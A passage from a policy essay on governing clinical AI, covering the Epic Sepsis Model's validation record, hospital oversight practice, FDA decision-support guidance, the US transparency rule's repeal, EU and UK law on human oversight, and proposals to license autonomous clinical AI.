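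By the same figures, the 900 patients with a physician have no reason to switch, since switching would double their risk of a wrong renewal. A state could offer the system first to people who can't get an appointment, although that would give the poor the less accurate service. That service would still be better than none, as long as the state kept trying to find them a physician.

This argument is weak support for WISeR, because every patient in the pilot who needs approval already has a doctor who wants to treat her. Automation can widen her access only by answering faster than a person would. CMS could argue that money saved on useless procedures pays for other people's care, but that argument depends on whether the refused procedures were useless.

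Automation may also fail the people who need it most. Doctronic and UpDoc send difficult cases to a clinician, which is a good safeguard in a city with several clinics. But in a town without a physician, a patient whose renewal the system declines may have nobody to call, and will then run out of medicine just as she would have without the system.

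## Governing predictive models in routine care

In the invented case of the man who died after a hip operation, the worst mistakes came before he reached the ward. A committee approved a risk model without testing it on the hospital's patients, and the hospital halved the nurses' checks on anyone with a low score. A hospital makes at least six such decisions between choosing a model and switching it off.

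| Step | What the hospital has to decide | Who is best placed to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Whether a score would solve a real problem | The department with the problem, and a committee that can refuse |
| Local validation | Whether the model works on this hospital's patients | Analysts who don't answer to the vendor |
| Threshold | How many false alerts one true alert is worth | The clinicians who will get the alerts, with patients' representatives |
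| Override | Who may depart from the score, and what it costs them | Senior nurses and physicians |
| Monitoring | Whether the model still works | One named person with time for the job |
| Withdrawal | When to switch it off | The same person, with authority to act that day |

Chang and colleagues found that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 held more than one group accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter held four groups accountable. Two-thirds had a special committee, and 41% relied partly on IT staff. Several groups can catch more errors than one, but each may assume that another has done the checking. England partly avoids this problem by requiring NHS organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician who oversees how the software's hazards are found and controlled.

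### Local validation and the Epic Sepsis Model

Local validation means testing a model on patients at the institution that will use it. A model can predict well where its developers built it and badly elsewhere, because hospitals treat different patients, order tests at different times and record the results differently.

The best-known example is the first sepsis model from the medical records company Epic, which trained it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

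With the alert threshold set at 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients it caught. The remaining 183, or one for every 38 stays flagged, had not received them in time. A hospital deciding whether to use the model should give the most weight to this last figure, because an alert might have helped those patients.

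Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. But a different threshold would not have changed the area under the curve, which measures performance across all thresholds. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

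Later studies of the model have had mixed results. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at a hospital system in Cleveland. Physicians and pharmacists saw Epic's warning for only one group. That group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the other group, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next month. A mediocre model can apparently help if the right people see its warnings and respond well.

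In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the model again at Michigan, using data on about 77,000 patients. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, hardly better than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data that appeared once clinicians already suspected an infection. A vendor and a hospital can therefore both report honest figures for the same model and still disagree about whether it is useful. When a hospital evaluates a model, it should count only the scores that arrive early enough to change what clinicians do.

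In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Alon Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" because a good report from the vendor doesn't guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

A small hospital can't learn much by testing a model only on its own patients. If the model catches 40 of the hospital's 50 sepsis cases, its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Perhaps two of those 50 patients have leukaemia, which is too few to reveal a weakness like the one Melissa Beebe suspected. Small hospitals would need to pool their results with others that treat similar patients.

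### Thresholds, overrides and switching the model off

Vendors often suggest an alert threshold. A hospital that accepts it without discussion also accepts the vendor's view of how many false alerts to tolerate for each true one. The hospital may need a different threshold on wards where the disease is rarer.

A clinician who has examined the patient should be able to override the risk score on her own authority, with a one-line reason on record. The hospital then has to review a sample of the cases where she followed the score as well as those where she overrode it. If it reviews only overrides, staff will learn that agreeing with the model is the easiest way to avoid questions, a lesson they may already be drawing from negligence law.

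Monitoring should track the number of alerts as well as patient outcomes, which arrive slowly and change when clinicians act on the scores. Alerts can be counted without waiting for outcomes, so they are a quicker sign of trouble. Wong and colleagues counted alerts from Epic's model at 24 US hospitals in the weeks before and after each hospital's first Covid-19 cases. After those cases, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

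The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because of the false alerts. This would have been harder for the hospital in the hip case, which had cut its routine checks because it had the model. A hospital like that can't withdraw the model safely until it has restored the old schedule and found the nurses to carry it out. Before launch, it should decide what would make it stop using the model, such as two months with a predictive value below 10%, and what staff will do instead.

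### How many hospitals evaluate their models

In 2024, 82% of American hospitals that used predictive AI reported testing models for accuracy, 74% reported testing them for bias, and 79% reported evaluating or monitoring them after deployment. Fewer hospitals reported doing each of these for most of their models.

| | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
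| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| After deployment | 58% | 20% | 18% |

A larger share of hospitals now test all or most of their models than in 2023, when 63% did so for accuracy and 44% for bias. But about four in ten still can't confirm that they monitor most of their models in use. The "don't know" answers are also worrying, because the respondent was typically the hospital's chief information officer. If that officer doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, it is hard to see who could order one switched off.

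The survey shows how many hospitals evaluate models but not how well they do it. A hospital that repeated Wong's analysis and one that read the vendor's report could both answer yes. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report testing locally for accuracy and bias, so their patients depend more on checks by regulators and vendors.

### Which models the FDA reviews

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support from that definition. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

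1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not direct or replace it. Software that advises patients is not exempt.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

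The FDA issued its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and corrected it slightly on 29 January. Under the old version, software generally had to offer several options to avoid regulation as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington reads this as a softer stance within the same overall approach in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

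Much depends on how urgent the decision is, as the FDA's own examples show.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
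| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and recent treatment | Detects sepsis and alerts staff |

Because of automation bias, the FDA doesn't rely on clinicians in a hurry to check a machine's suggestion, since they have no time to consider anything else. That is sensible, but clinicians with time may not check well either. The physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had 75 minutes for six cases, and bad advice still lowered their scores considerably.

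Decisions made without time pressure can also do serious harm. A model like AID-SURG, which estimates the risk of death within a year of bowel cancer surgery, closely resembles the transplant example and would probably not be reviewed, even though clinicians fear it would lead to undertreatment. The guidance would require review of a sepsis alert that a nurse can dismiss in seconds, but not necessarily of a score that leads clinicians to rule out surgery.

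The FDA does not always review software that it considers a device. Its guidance is not binding, and hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years without FDA authorisation. The agency first authorised an AI tool for sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024.

### The end of the American transparency rule

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, required vendors of certified electronic record systems to give hospitals a plain-language description of each predictive tool in those systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the systems, issued the rule, and vendors had to comply by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what the description, often called a model card, had to include, such as the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, who paid for it, and the data its developers used for training and testing. More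 than 96% of hospitals have certified systems, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

Those duties end on 28 December 2026, when ONC's new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect. ONC proposed in December 2025 to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria and, after many objections, abolished 14, but it kept its plan for AI. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that vendors will no longer have to provide the descriptions or meet the requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools.

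ONC's reason is that, according to developers, most clinicians did not engage with this information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Both claims are believable, but low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the descriptions were useless, especially when it is reported by the companies that had to write them. A nurse with a deteriorating patient won't stop to read about training data. The committee that chooses the model does have time to read, and before testing starts it needs to know whether a tool does badly on, for example, patients taking beta-blockers.

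Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements and reports commenters' warnings that the work would shift from vendors to hospitals. A chain of 50 hospitals can probably insist on a description, but an independent rural hospital may have to take the standard contract. Developers who want to stay exempt also have a reason to keep describing a tool's data and testing in plain language, because the FDA's fourth condition calls for it.

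### Human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, and AI for uses listed in the Act, such as triaging emergency patients and pricing health insurance. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse their output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

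The two articles clearly cover competence and authority, two of the five conditions for real oversight. Time might count as "support", but the Act doesn't say how much a reviewer should have. It also doesn't require that reviewers have information about the patient from outside the model or learn the outcomes of their past overrides. A hospital could satisfy much of the text even if it gave a trained physician with the power to stop the system only 20 minutes to approve its output for 200 patients.

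In July 2026 an amending law gave hospitals more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Article 14 in its present form may therefore never apply to many hospital models.

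Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions, such as when a person has given explicit consent, are narrower for decisions that use health data. When an organisation relies on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

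For years, an organisation could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply because a human made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA maintained that the decision was the bank's. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

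The ruling was about credit, and courts have yet to settle how far it applies to medicine. Its reasoning would apply to a hospital where a high predicted risk nearly always leads to a refusal to operate, even if a surgeon signs the letter, but not to one where physicians regularly weigh the score and set it aside. Because the test depends on how people use a score, a hospital's own figures on how often physicians override it might become evidence.

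Britain has kept its own version of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it for many decisions but kept tighter limits on those that rely on health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so signing off on a prediction without reading it should not be enough.

The British device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, is still working out its approach to AI. Much medical software in Great Britain sits in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. The agency plans to move a lot of this software into higher classes that require independent assessment. Since 2024 it has run AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test difficult products together. In June 2025 it tightened makers' duties to monitor devices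 after sale. That September it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare, and asked it to report in 2026.

### Does requiring oversight excuse bad models?

Article 14 and the FDA's fourth condition both rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for them.

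The evidence on automation bias supports his first criticism. The FDA's exemption illustrates the second, since it lets a tool avoid the agency's oversight on the grounds that a clinician could check it. The agency says some developers may need to test whether users understand the information they get, but it doesn't generally ask for proof that clinicians who have the information catch the tool's errors.

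Green would reverse the order. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the plan requires. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A hospital could meet the first part for a sepsis model by describing how often staff now recognise sepsis too late, reporting the model's local validation, and showing from a trial with planted errors how many wrong scores its nurses catch. The physician with the Monday list could not pass such a test, so her clinic would have to change the arrangement or drop it. The proposal would also have been useful for WISeR, because Medicare gave private companies a financial interest in refusals before anyone had shown that their reviewers would catch the wrong ones.

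The second part suits medicine less well. Green was writing about governments, which use algorithms in policing and welfare and can often do without them. A hospital that waits a year for public approval of a good model keeps missing cases of sepsis, and nobody asked it to justify the unaided clinical judgement that the model would improve. A typical hospital may also use dozens of risk scores, and few citizens would attend a hearing on each.

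The burden of justification could instead grow as more of the decision is delegated to the model. A score that only informs physicians might need a page of justification and a local test. One that sets the default, or denies someone treatment, would need evidence that oversight works and a published explanation that patients' representatives have had a chance to challenge. This keeps the most valuable part of Green's argument, that an institution has to show its human check works before relying on it.

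### Licensing AI like a clinician

Evidence that clinicians can check a system case by case is irrelevant if the system acts without their approval. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether such systems should be licensed, as doctors are. They note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a language model responds to almost any request.

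Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel worked out a version of the idea in JAMA in April 2026. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how much physicians add to a good AI system, so their agreement here is notable. The article's opening, which IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) reproduces, is about agents that make decisions about care without a clinician's review of each case. Bergman told Penn LDI how one might get a licence to work in a rural clinic that has lost its physicians:

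1. It scores at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, where human clinicians review a set number of its cases.
3. It gets a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
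4. It has to renew the licence every year or two, and monitoring continues in between.

A new federal office, paid for by developers' fees, would run the scheme, and its certification would bind the states.

The plan has a clear advantage over device regulation because it examines a system in use in a particular place. Bergman says that clinical risk "lives at the deployment layer", and the history of Epic's sepsis model supports him.

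The exams are its weakest part. They were written for people, and people who pass them can usually also tell when a patient looks ill, which a model that passes may not be able to do. Language models that scored better on other medical tests were only moderately safer on NOHARM, the test built from real consultations. The supervised period would therefore have to provide most of the evidence, and it would need to be long. Showing with 95% confidence that a system makes serious errors in fewer than one case in 1,000 would require about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A clinic with 20 patients a day would take over seven months to see that many. Reviewers would also have to assess patients without seeing the system's answer, or automation bias would lead them to miss some of its errors.

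A licence would also have to allow for the ways software differs from a doctor. A company can replace a model overnight, so a licence should cover one version and require a new test after any substantial change. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a mistake that would harm one doctor's patients could harm people in hundreds of clinics. But a regulator can stop every copy at once by suspending the licence.

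According to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), American Medical Association delegates instead voted in June 2026 to seek laws requiring AI tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", with auditable evidence that the tools are safe and effective. They also asked the association to study licensing for autonomous systems. The American Academy of Family Physicians supports AI whose output physicians can verify, but its speaker wanted more study before a resolution.

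One delegate described an AI program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin level, 11.2, for a reading of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. A physician would probably have noticed the mistake, but a simple check of the test's name and units would also have caught it. The case is therefore a better argument for testing such programs than for having a physician approve everything they do.

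Another delegate, Leanna Knight, worried that companies would mostly deploy AI in poor communities, where patients would get "algorithmic care" while others saw a doctor. Bergman's example is one of those communities. He would answer that its patients now wait weeks or drive for hours, and that helping existing physicians work faster with AI can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. Whether the AMA's policy rules out his clinic depends on what "direction" means. If a distant physician can direct the system by setting its limits and reviewing its results, as with insulin dosing, the two proposals are compatible. If she has to approve each case, the clinic can see only as many patients as she has time for.

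Supporters of autonomous AI suspect physicians of guarding their income. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, includes a finding that regulation must not protect the economic interests of "human incumbents". ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, another model bill, would make autonomous AI a new class of healthcare provider that states license and pay. Physicians have a financial interest in the outcome, as do the companies that would collect those payments, but neither interest shows whether a system is safe.

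Bergman would leave tests of clinical competence to the federal government and have states regulate matters such as supervision, transparency and insurance coverage. Congress has not created the office he wants, and states are considering more than 250 bills on AI in healthcare. Bressman advises states that go ahead with licensing to set clear standards themselves rather than leave this to developers.
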